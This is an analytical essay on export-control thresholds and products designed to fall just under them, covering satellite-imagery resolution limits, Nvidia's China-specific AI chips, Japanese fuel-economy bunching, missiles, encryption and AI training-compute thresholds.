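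The Wassenaar record is more mixed. In 2013 members removed magnetic tape recorders for instruments from the list after disk storage had replaced them, and relaxed a control on certain plastics because foreign suppliers sold them. In 2014 they removed outdated controls on vessels and a group of thermoplastics that had failed to compete with other materials for structural uses. The American rule for that year revised 42 entries, added one and removed one.

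Raising a threshold can free many products from control without removing an entry from the list, so counting entries misses much of what changed. In 2014, for example, members raised the bandwidth limit for certain signal analysers from 85 to 170 megahertz to accommodate a new Wi-Fi standard. They also raised a limit for telecommunications technology from 120 to 560 gigabits per second. These changes probably helped exporters more than the removal of tape recorders from the list, because few people still wanted to buy tape recorders.

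Removals don't refute the critics, because many of the removed items had already lost their commercial or military value. The threshold increases are better evidence against the critics. CoCom could also relax controls by granting exceptions for items that stayed on the list, and by the 1970s members were requesting thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. A short list that governments enforce may give more protection than a long one with thousands of exceptions.

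The critics' case is strongest for national controls aimed at a particular rival, because a government can add items without other countries' agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires consensus, which slows additions but also lets one cautious member keep an outdated entry on the list. Since 2022, much of the growth has moved to national and EU lists, over which Russia has no veto. Even so, the EU's 2026 update relaxed several thresholds for industrial goods while extending the controls on chips.

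## Resolution limits on commercial satellite images

The Wassenaar members weigh foreign availability alongside several other criteria. Since 2020, the United States has used foreign availability as the main test in its rules for commercial satellite images. Before that, American officials mostly limited resolution, the amount of detail in an image.

The usual measure of resolution is ground sample distance, the width of the square of ground that one pixel covers. Halving it puts four times as many pixels on the same object. The table shows the effect for a tank about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide.

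| Ground sample distance | Pixels covering the tank | What an analyst can typically recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | A quarter of one pixel | Runways, harbours, large buildings |
| 1 m | About 25 | Large aircraft, and vehicles but rarely their type |
| 0.5 m | About 100 | Cars as distinct from lorries, and broad types of fighter aircraft |
| 0.25 m | About 390 | Differences between similar vehicles, and small equipment |

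The last column is a rough guide, because recognition also depends on light, contrast and what the analyst already knows about the site.

Resolution made sense as a stand-in for military usefulness because an attacker usually has to recognise a target before hitting it. It is also easy to check. For a camera pointing straight down,

ground sample distance = altitude × detector width ÷ focal length

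A camera with detectors 8 micrometres wide and a focal length of 10 metres, flying at 500 kilometres, has a ground sample distance of 0.4 metres. An official can calculate this from the design before launch, and a company whose satellite takes sharper images than the limit allows can comply by blurring the images it sells.

### From 10 metres to 0.25 metres

In the late 1970s, American policy limited civil satellites to a resolution of about 10 metres and reserved finer detail for spy satellites. France launched its SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold 10-metre images, and the Soviet Union soon offered 5-metre ones. The Reagan administration dropped the limit in 1988.

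The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 made it easier for companies to get a licence for a private satellite. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. In March 1994 President Clinton directed officials to look favourably on systems comparable to those already available or planned elsewhere. He also kept the government's power to order a company to stop collecting or selling certain images during a crisis, which officials call shutter control.

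| Date | Finest images American companies could sell | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1 m | Russia began selling 2 m images in 1992, and Lockheed applied for a 1 m licence in 1993 |
| 2000 | 0.5 m, after a 24-hour delay | American companies applied, expecting foreign rivals to reach 1 m |
| 2014 | 0.25 m, after a transition period | DigitalGlobe applied in 2013, when France's Pléiades satellites supplied 0.5 m images |

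Foreign competition was the main argument each time for relaxing the limit, but each new limit allowed finer images than foreign companies were selling, because officials were trying to keep American companies ahead. The limits still restricted some products. Before 2014, for example, DigitalGlobe had to degrade images from its GeoEye-1 satellite from about 0.41 metres to 0.5 metres for commercial customers.

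The number of foreign satellites also grew. According to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), no private imaging satellites existed in 1992. By 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems, and over the next 14 years other countries launched or planned more than 250.

### The special limit on images of Israel

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which allows American companies to sell images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available commercially from elsewhere. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2019) explains that the restricted area also includes the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. NPR (2023) reports that the limit was 2 metres for more than two decades. An analyst told NPR that no such limit protects the United States.

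The amendment ties the resolution limit to what the market offers, but the limit changes only when officials check the market. Pléiades images at 0.5 metres had been on sale since about 2012. NOAA published a finding on foreign availability in October 2018, yet its 2019 proposal still used a limit of 2 metres.

Archaeologists were among those who pressed for change. *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020) describes the campaign that Fradley and his late colleague Andrea Zerbini led because the limit was obstructing their project on endangered heritage sites. In July 2020 the Commerce Department found that images at 0.4 metres were "readily and consistently available" from foreign companies and adopted that figure as the new limit, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*. An image at 0.4 metres has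 25 times as many pixels as a 2-metre image of the same area.

In Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020), an Israeli defence official warned that terrorist groups could use the sharper images to locate military and civilian sites. If the Commerce Department's finding was right, those groups could already have bought such images abroad. The change may still have made the images cheaper and easier to find, since popular services such as Google Earth use American suppliers.

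### Sorting satellites by what others already sell

NOAA's 2019 proposal would have sorted all private satellites by risk. To count as low-risk, a system could have a resolution no finer than 15 metres in black and white or 30 metres in colour. NOAA took these values from Landsat, the government's own civil satellites. A low-risk system also could not:

- photograph the same place more than once in 24 hours
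- record video
- publish images within 12 hours of taking them
- take detailed pictures at night
- include more than three satellites

NOAA estimated that about 40 percent of existing licensees would have qualified as low-risk, most of them educational institutions. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would be high-risk and that a fixed list of numbers was too rigid. The Commerce Department agreed, but decided against raising the thresholds because it expected to have to rewrite them repeatedly as foreign satellites improved.

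The final rule, published in May 2020, instead sorts systems by whether anyone else can supply "substantially the same" raw data:

- **Tier 1:** suppliers outside American licensing offer such data. The company has only the duties that the law requires and is exempt from shutter control.
- **Tier 2:** only other American licensees offer it. The company must be ready to obey a shutter-control order.
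- **Tier 3:** nobody else offers it. The government can add temporary conditions as well.

If an American company launches a radar satellite that takes sharper images than any other, the satellite starts in Tier 3. It moves to Tier 2 when a second American company matches that sharpness and can move to Tier 1 when a foreign company does. The Commerce Department can make each change without a new law or rule. The Departments of Defense and State can argue for a different tier on security or foreign policy grounds.

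Temporary conditions last one year, with up to two extensions of a year each. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can request more time. The conditions are meant to give the government time to adapt, for example by hiding sensitive equipment, before a foreign company sells the same capability.

The department's best example was radar, where American licences limited companies to a resolution of 0.5 metres while some foreign companies sold images at 0.24 metres. Even if the department let American companies match that resolution, it wrote, they would be "no better than tied for first place". It also argued that strict American rules had led some operators to set up abroad.

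The GAO criticised officials for relying on availability in controlling computers when the law also required them to study military use. The satellite rule avoids that conflict because availability is its stated test. The reasoning is sound if a foreign supplier offers an equivalent product and will sell it to anyone, but "substantially the same" leaves room for argument. A foreign satellite that passes over a base once a week is a poor substitute for a group of satellites that photographs it every day, even if the images are equally sharp.

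The first Tier 3 conditions reached their three-year limit on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them, according to Spatial Source's *NOAA removes restrictive EO licence conditions*. NOAA narrowed some other restrictions. An executive at Umbra, an American radar satellite company, told Payload that NOAA had lifted every resolution limit except the one over Israel.

### What resolution leaves out

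A limit on image resolution does not account for how often satellites photograph a site, which matters when the target moves. Suppose a missile launcher stays at a site for two days. One satellite photographs the site at 0.3 metres every ten days, and a group of smaller satellites photographs it at 3 metres every day. The single satellite has a 20 percent chance of passing while the launcher is there, and the group passes twice. If clouds hide the site half the time, at random, the chance of a cloud-free picture of the launcher is 10 percent for the single satellite and 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent for the group. At 3 metres an analyst might not recognise the launcher, but could see that something had arrived and order a sharper image. A limit of 1 metre would restrict the single satellite but not the group.

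Optical resolution also doesn't measure what other sensors can do. Radar works at night and through cloud, and thermal infrared can show whether an engine or a building is warm. Software can reveal more by comparing images automatically. The investigative group Bellingcat, for example, used a tool that finds war damage in free radar data from the European Sentinel-1 satellite. NOAA's rule covers raw data and early processing but not later analysis, so an image's legal status doesn't depend on how good the customer's software is.

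Fakti.bg's *At US request* reports that in July 2026 the European Union delayed publishing some Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images by 24 hours at the request of the United States. The images covered part of the Gulf of Oman, where the American navy was blockading Iran. Sentinel-2 images have a resolution of 10 metres at best, the level that American policy allowed civil satellites in the 1970s. A fresh image at that resolution can still show where large ships are, so officials delayed the images instead of reducing their detail.

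German law takes all this into account more directly. The Satellite Data Security Act of 2007, which Germany passed as its TerraSAR-X radar satellite entered service, requires a company with a high-grade satellite to check the sensitivity of each request. The check considers:

- how much information the data contain, given the sensor and the processing
- which area they show
- how soon after collection the customer would receive them
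- who the customer is, and where the data would go

If the request is sensitive, the company needs a government permit before it can supply the data. An old image of a farm and a fresh image of an air base can be treated differently even if they come from the same camera. This system matches the danger more closely than a resolution limit does, but it requires a check on every order and depends on customers being honest about who they are. It also can't stop a foreign company from selling the same image, which was the Commerce Department's main objection to American limits.

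### Requests to withhold images in wartime

American officials have usually preferred to persuade or pay companies instead of using shutter control. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the government had never formally invoked it. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. After the war in Gaza began in 2023, the American companies Planet Labs and Maxar limited or delayed images of the region. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with several unnamed companies to restrict images of its territory because it feared Russia would exploit them.

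The largest restriction came in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 6 March, Planet, which has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the world's land once a day, began delaying new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. Days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. The company said at the time that this was its own decision, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April it said it would withhold the images indefinitely because the government had asked all satellite companies to do so. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted access but said it had received no explicit request.

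Under the 2020 rule, a formal order must cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary. A voluntary request has no such limits and can reach companies exempt from shutter control. A company may also find it hard to refuse a government that is one of its largest customers. Defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of Planet's business.

By early July, Planet had released about 250,000 of the withheld images, which showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. Restrictions remained for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. In October, the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the restricted zones had shrunk significantly. But Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*,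 says the New York Times reported in November that the administration was again pressing companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones.

The evidence that open sales helped Iran is weak. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies, but this doesn't prove that the images were harmless, because governments rarely reveal how they pick targets. Iran had its own satellite images, and news organisations reported that it received targeting data from Russia and images from China, which suggests that it could manage without American images.

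The benefits of open sales are easier to document. In the first days of the war, journalists used Planet's images to show damage at an elementary school where a strike had killed 175 people. Several news organisations concluded that the United States had probably carried out the strike, though the Pentagon initially disputed this. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours, while people still disagree about what happened.

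Investigators found partial substitutes for the missing images after the blackout began. The Washington Post used images released by Iran to look for damage at American bases and checked them against older Planet images and blurrier European ones. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Other journalists bought images from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. The blackout therefore made reporting slower and less certain but did not keep the damage secret.

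Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that adversaries should not get fresh images for targeting, but he thought a two-week delay solved that problem and saw little reason for an indefinite one. That seems right for aircraft, ships and troops, which will usually have moved by then. It is less clear for fixed equipment such as a large radar, because a two-week-old image could still show Iran whether it needed to strike again. A government could withhold images of particular bases for longer without extending the delay for the whole region.

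A long blackout may also push customers to foreign suppliers. After the United States temporarily cut Ukraine off from government-bought images in 2025, Vantor and similar companies saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems. Some experts told CJR that the 2026 blackout could have a similar effect. If foreign companies then match more of what American satellites offer, more American systems will qualify for Tier 1, and the US government will have less formal power to restrict them.

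## Products built to fall just below a limit

DigitalGlobe complied with the American resolution limit by blurring the images it sold. Manufacturers can similarly design hardware to fall just below a regulatory threshold.

A sharp threshold rewards building products just below it, because a tiny change in the control parameter brings a large change in obligations. In the pump example, a 50-bar pump needs a licence for every export and a 49-bar pump needs none, though few customers would notice the difference. The maker of a 51-bar pump will probably lower its pressure to below 50 bar, but the maker of a 90-bar pump probably won't, because its customers are paying for the pressure. Economists call the resulting excess of products just below the threshold bunching. Reactors designed for fuel at 19.75 percent enrichment are one example.

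### Measuring bunching: Japanese cars

To show bunching, researchers need to compare the number of products near a threshold with an estimate of how many there would have been without the rule, since products of that size might have been popular anyway.

*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) makes such an estimate for Japanese cars. Japan sets fuel-economy targets by weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. Under the older of the two schedules in the paper, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms, but only 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kilograms. Each manufacturer has to meet the targets on average across its sales, so adding enough weight to move one model into a heavier class helps the whole company comply.

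Their data covered every new model on sale from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 versions a year. They took four steps:

1. Sort the cars into 10-kilogram bands by weight and count each band.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands where a new target begins.
3. Raise the curve between the thresholds, because the extra cars at each threshold must have come from somewhere. Ito and Sallee assumed that they came from the weight class just below.
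4. Compare the actual count at each threshold with the curve.

At 1,520 kilograms there were 285 more cars than the curve predicted, which implies about 389 cars instead of 104, or 3.75 times the expected number. The cars that had moved gained an average of 115 kilograms. At 2,020 kilograms the count was 8.5 times the expected number.

The result depends on the curve. The best evidence that the peaks do not simply reflect engineers' preference for certain weights came in 2009, when the government introduced a schedule with different thresholds and the peaks moved to them.

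Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10 percent of models heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. The rule was meant to save fuel, but it led companies to build heavier cars, which burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Using an American estimate of how weight affects fatal accidents, the researchers calculated that the added danger costs about $2,000 per affected car, or $1 billion a year. The total is rough because it applies the 10 percent, a share of models, to the 5 million cars sold each year, which is right only if the heavier models sell about as well as the others.

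A sloping target, like the American one based on a car's length and width, removes the jumps that cause bunching. It still rewards larger cars, though, and Ito and Sallee's theory predicts more distortion when manufacturers can more easily change the attribute that sets the target. Regulators therefore have a reason to choose an attribute that is expensive to change.

The Japanese redesigns worked against the purpose of the rule, but in export control a redesign can also mean that the rule has succeeded. A manufacturer might sell a 49-bar pump to stay below a 50-bar limit. That pump is inadequate for a weapon that needs 50 bar, but the danger is unchanged if the weapon works at 45. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence that sales figures can't provide, such as how well the redesigned product performs the dangerous task, how cheaply a buyer can make up the difference, and what buyers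 have done with it.

### AI chips and the October 2022 rule

AI chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers use them first to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers with the help of large amounts of data, and then to run it for users, which engineers call inference. Three attributes matter most:

- how fast the chip calculates
- its memory bandwidth, or how fast it can read data from its own memory
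- its link speed, or how fast it can exchange data with other chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell the most powerful of these chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of calculating speed and had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

BIS now calls the first measure Total Processing Performance (TPP). The formula is

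TPP = *R* × *L*

where *R* is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second and *L* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip can handle several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600 GB/s. BIS seems to have drawn both limits around this one product, much as officials had once set a computer threshold just above an expected Intel machine.

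A chip had to reach both limits to be controlled, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one attribute. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, the H100, and sold the result in China as the H800. The H800 kept a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

Restricting link speed is reasonable because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a buyer could make up much of the loss with clever software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, using programs that let the chips calculate while they waited for data. V3 performed nearly as well as the best American models of its day. The evidence therefore favours the view that the rule failed for the H800. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that supports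 the controls, notes that the chip was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

### The October 2023 rule and the H20

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the 2022 rule. BIS dropped link speed and added a second measure, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip now fell under the strictest controls if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify BIS in advance before sending lower-tier chips to China, and BIS could still refuse.

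The density limit stops a manufacturer from dividing one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a low TPP. At the density of an H100, a chip of only 82 square millimetres, a tenth of the H100's size, would reach a TPP of 1,600 and need a licence. To stay below the limits, a manufacturer has to spread computing power over much more silicon, which costs money.

Nvidia answered with the H20. Both it and the H100 have an area of 814 square millimetres. For 16-bit numbers, the calculations are:

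- **H100:** 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830 TPP, and 15,830 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4 density
- **H20:** 148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP, and 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9 density

The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400, and its density is below 3.2, so it fell outside both tiers. Nvidia also made the RTX 4090 D for China. This version of its best gaming card has a TPP of about 4,700, just below the limit of 4,800 for chips not intended for data centres.

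The unreduced chips are on sale in other countries, so there is little need to estimate the limit's effect by fitting a smooth curve, as Ito and Sallee did with thousands of cars. A handful of chips is too few for that method. The table shows what Nvidia changed.

| Chip | Sales to China | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until autumn 2022 | 4,992 | 2,000 | 600 |
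| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 4,992 | 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | Restricted from the start | 15,830 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 2023 | 15,830 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | From 2024, restricted in April 2025 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 2026, under licence | 15,830 | 4,800 | 900 |

For the A800 and H800, Nvidia cut link speed and kept calculating speed. For the H20, it cut calculating speed by 85 percent, restored full link speed, and gave the chip more memory bandwidth than the H100. The 2023 rule set no threshold for link speed or memory bandwidth.

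### What the H20 lost and what it kept

Nvidia gave up real capability in the H20 for training, which depends mainly on calculating speed because the chip reuses each number it reads from memory many times. Matching the calculating speed of one H100 takes almost seven H20s (15,830 ÷ 2,368). IFP reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, or roughly $12,300 each. Replacing one H100 would therefore cost over $80,000, at least twice the prices commonly reported for an H100, before the extra electricity and buildings.

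Running a model is different because the chip has to read the whole model from memory to write each new word or part of a word. Suppose a model is made of 70 billion 8-bit numbers, which take up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, or the whole model about 48 times. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, or the whole model about 57 times. That makes the H20 19 percent faster, close to IFP's figure of 20 percent for inference.

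The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once. A chip can answer several users with a single reading of the model, but each extra user adds calculations. A word takes about 140 billion operations in this example, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers. With more than about 44 simultaneous users, calculation takes the H20 longer than reading takes the H100, and the H100 is faster. The example ignores the memory each conversation needs, which would favour the H20 again when conversations are long. The H20 was therefore better than the H100 for some kinds of inference and worse for others, but the rule treated it as far less capable for everything.

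This mattered less when BIS wrote the 2023 rule. IFP explains that inference then played a small part in developing advanced models, but developers now use it to generate training data and to let models work through a problem at length before answering. In the pump example, the pumps improved while the weapon stayed the same. Here the use that officials worried about also changed, so an attribute they had left out became important.

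In December 2024 BIS restricted the fast memory that these chips use, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* records. But according to IFP, the restriction covered memory sold separately and exempted memory already packaged with a chip. IFP suggested adding memory bandwidth to the two existing control parameters. That seems the right response, since lowering the TPP limit would have caught many weaker chips without accounting for memory bandwidth.

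### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits, she would control it the next day, but the government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025. Nvidia then disclosed that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer, a use that a separate rule already restricted. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell, which shows the risk of designing a product to a limit that can change before the stock is sold.

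In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed course and said it would license the H20. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In December President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with faster memory.

BIS changed its rules to match in January 2026, promising to consider applications case by case, rather than presume a refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that these limits are roughly at the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the limit. BIS had fitted the limits to existing chips, the reverse of what happened with the H20, which Nvidia built to fit a limit. The new rule did at least take memory bandwidth into account, though only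 to decide which applications would get a more favourable review.

The export conditions were stricter than the limits. Exports of H200 chips to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Importing them for testing also triggered a 25 percent tariff.

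Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s under this policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips it was likely to make that year. They also point out that American officials had not made clear whether they wanted to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or influence the conditions in which they develop, a problem that technical measurements cannot solve. The H20 looks like a partial success if the aim was to slow training, but a failure if it was to deny China advanced AI services. Officials who wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips would have judged the H20 by its sales and counted a more useful chip as a better result.

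In practice China's government decided how many H200s arrived. An American official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's family to China after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the latest quarter. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

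James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks the chip controls will fail as the MTOPS limits did. He argues that buyers will combine weaker chips and that China will build a stronger industry of its own. The second prediction is plausible, but the events of 2026 don't show that American controls are the main reason China is building up its industry. China held back imports even when the United States allowed them, and Tang and Tran found no sign that the looser policy had weakened its drive for self-sufficiency. As for Chinese substitutes, IFP reported in 2025 that Huawei's best chip had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance and that Huawei could make only a limited number.

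The newest American rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates rented computing power as well as exported chips. It took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the chips at linked sites.

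Adding up the chips addresses part of the clustering problem that undermined the old computer controls. However, the rule counts an H200 the same as an H100, although the H200 has 43 percent more memory bandwidth, so it has the same gap that the H20 exposed. The rule also creates a new limit to stay just below, and some data centres will presumably offer Chinese customers slightly fewer than 750 chips. Before BIS issued the rule, several experts in Tang and Tran's working group said that if a customer could split a job among ten clusters, a threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. A threshold that low would also subject more ordinary researchers and businesses to checks.

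### Slow cameras and short-range missiles

Thermal cameras form an image from heat, so they work in the dark. Soldiers use them to find and follow targets, and electricians use them to find overheating cables. The Wassenaar list exempts many uncooled thermal cameras if they record no more than 9 frames a second. Manufacturers therefore sell versions limited to 9 frames a second of cameras that would otherwise run at 30 or 60.

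The lower frame rate makes almost no difference to an electrician inspecting a cable, because the cable doesn't move. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 1.9 metres between frames at 9 frames a second, compared with about 0.3 metres at 60. That makes it much harder to aim at the car or guide a missile towards it. The rule seems to work for moving targets, provided that the camera's frame rate can't be raised. It does little to stop a lookout from using the camera to see whether someone is standing in a field at night. A trial in which operators tried to detect and track people at both frame rates would show how much military value the slower camera keeps.

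The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments founded in 1987, is strictest about missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The founders chose 500 kilograms as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that would matter in the smaller regions where a war might turn nuclear. Several exporters advertise missiles just below these limits. Russia offers the Iskander-E with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, and India and Russia long gave the range of their BrahMos missile as 290 kilometres.

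These missiles are barely less dangerous than ones at the limit. If air resistance and the curve of the Earth are ignored, range increases with the square of speed, so a ballistic missile that flies 280 kilometres needs only 3.5 percent more speed to reach 300. Without the rule, however, buyers might have chosen a missile with a longer range. Russia's own version of the Iskander reportedly reaches about 500 kilometres, so it can threaten roughly three times the area that the export version can from the same launch site. The export version is much less capable, but it could still carry a nuclear warhead to a nearby city.

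An advertised range can also understate what a design can do, so the regime counts the greatest range a missile can achieve with full tanks rather than the advertised range. It also takes into account that a lighter payload allows a longer flight. India joined the regime in 2016 and the following year tested a BrahMos with a range of about 450 kilometres, which suggests that 290 kilometres was never close to the design's physical limit. Flight tests and engineering analysis are therefore better evidence than the manufacturer's figure.

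### Export-grade encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. In the 1990s the United States generally allowed companies to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, while American customers could buy software with 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French student found a key this way in eight days, using spare time on more than a hundred computers.

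Companies responded by selling two versions, with weaker encryption in the one for export. The rule worked in that American intelligence agencies could read messages that stronger software would have protected. But foreign governments and well-organised criminals could get strong encryption from other countries or write it themselves from published methods, so those who lost security were mostly ordinary customers. Officials judging a redesigned product need to know which buyers will end up with it, as well as how much weaker it is.

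The controls also hurt American software makers. Lewis writes that foreign companies were displacing them until the government removed the restrictions, after which the American companies regained the lead. The government first raised the limit to 56 bits, but initially only for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In September 1999 it announced that it would largely abandon key-length limits for retail products, and the new rules followed in January 2000. The Wassenaar list still uses 56 bits to define which encryption it covers, but exempts most mass-market software.

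Many websites and browsers kept the weak export settings after the limits ended so that they could still communicate with older software. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone able to interfere with a connection could make a modern browser and a website use export-grade keys, even though both supported much stronger ones. Websites vulnerable to FREAK included those of the White House and the National Security Agency, which had pressed for the limits. Browser makers then blocked the old settings, fifteen years after the limits had ended.

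## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

The American chip controls depend on how fast a chip can calculate, while other AI rules depend on a model's training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what the model can do and how much harm it might cause. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

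### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model uses the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

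Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at peak speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, 1,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

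Proponents give several reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. More training compute generally makes a model more capable. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts most universities and small firms.

### The thresholds and the reasons for them

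President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was lower, at 10²³, because specialised models need far less compute.

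The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains the European and American thresholds in terms of the models that existed at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the European threshold covered it and similar models. The American threshold, about five times GPT-4's total, was meant for future models, whose abilities nobody could yet test. No known model exceeded it in 2024.

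This explains which models each government wanted to cover, but not why models would become dangerous at those thresholds. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that none of the policies justified its number. That criticism seems right, because the governments chose the values by looking at existing models and making a judgement about the next ones, without calculating harm.

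In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an inexpensive first screen. It also warned against thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees, because a small company can build an influential model.

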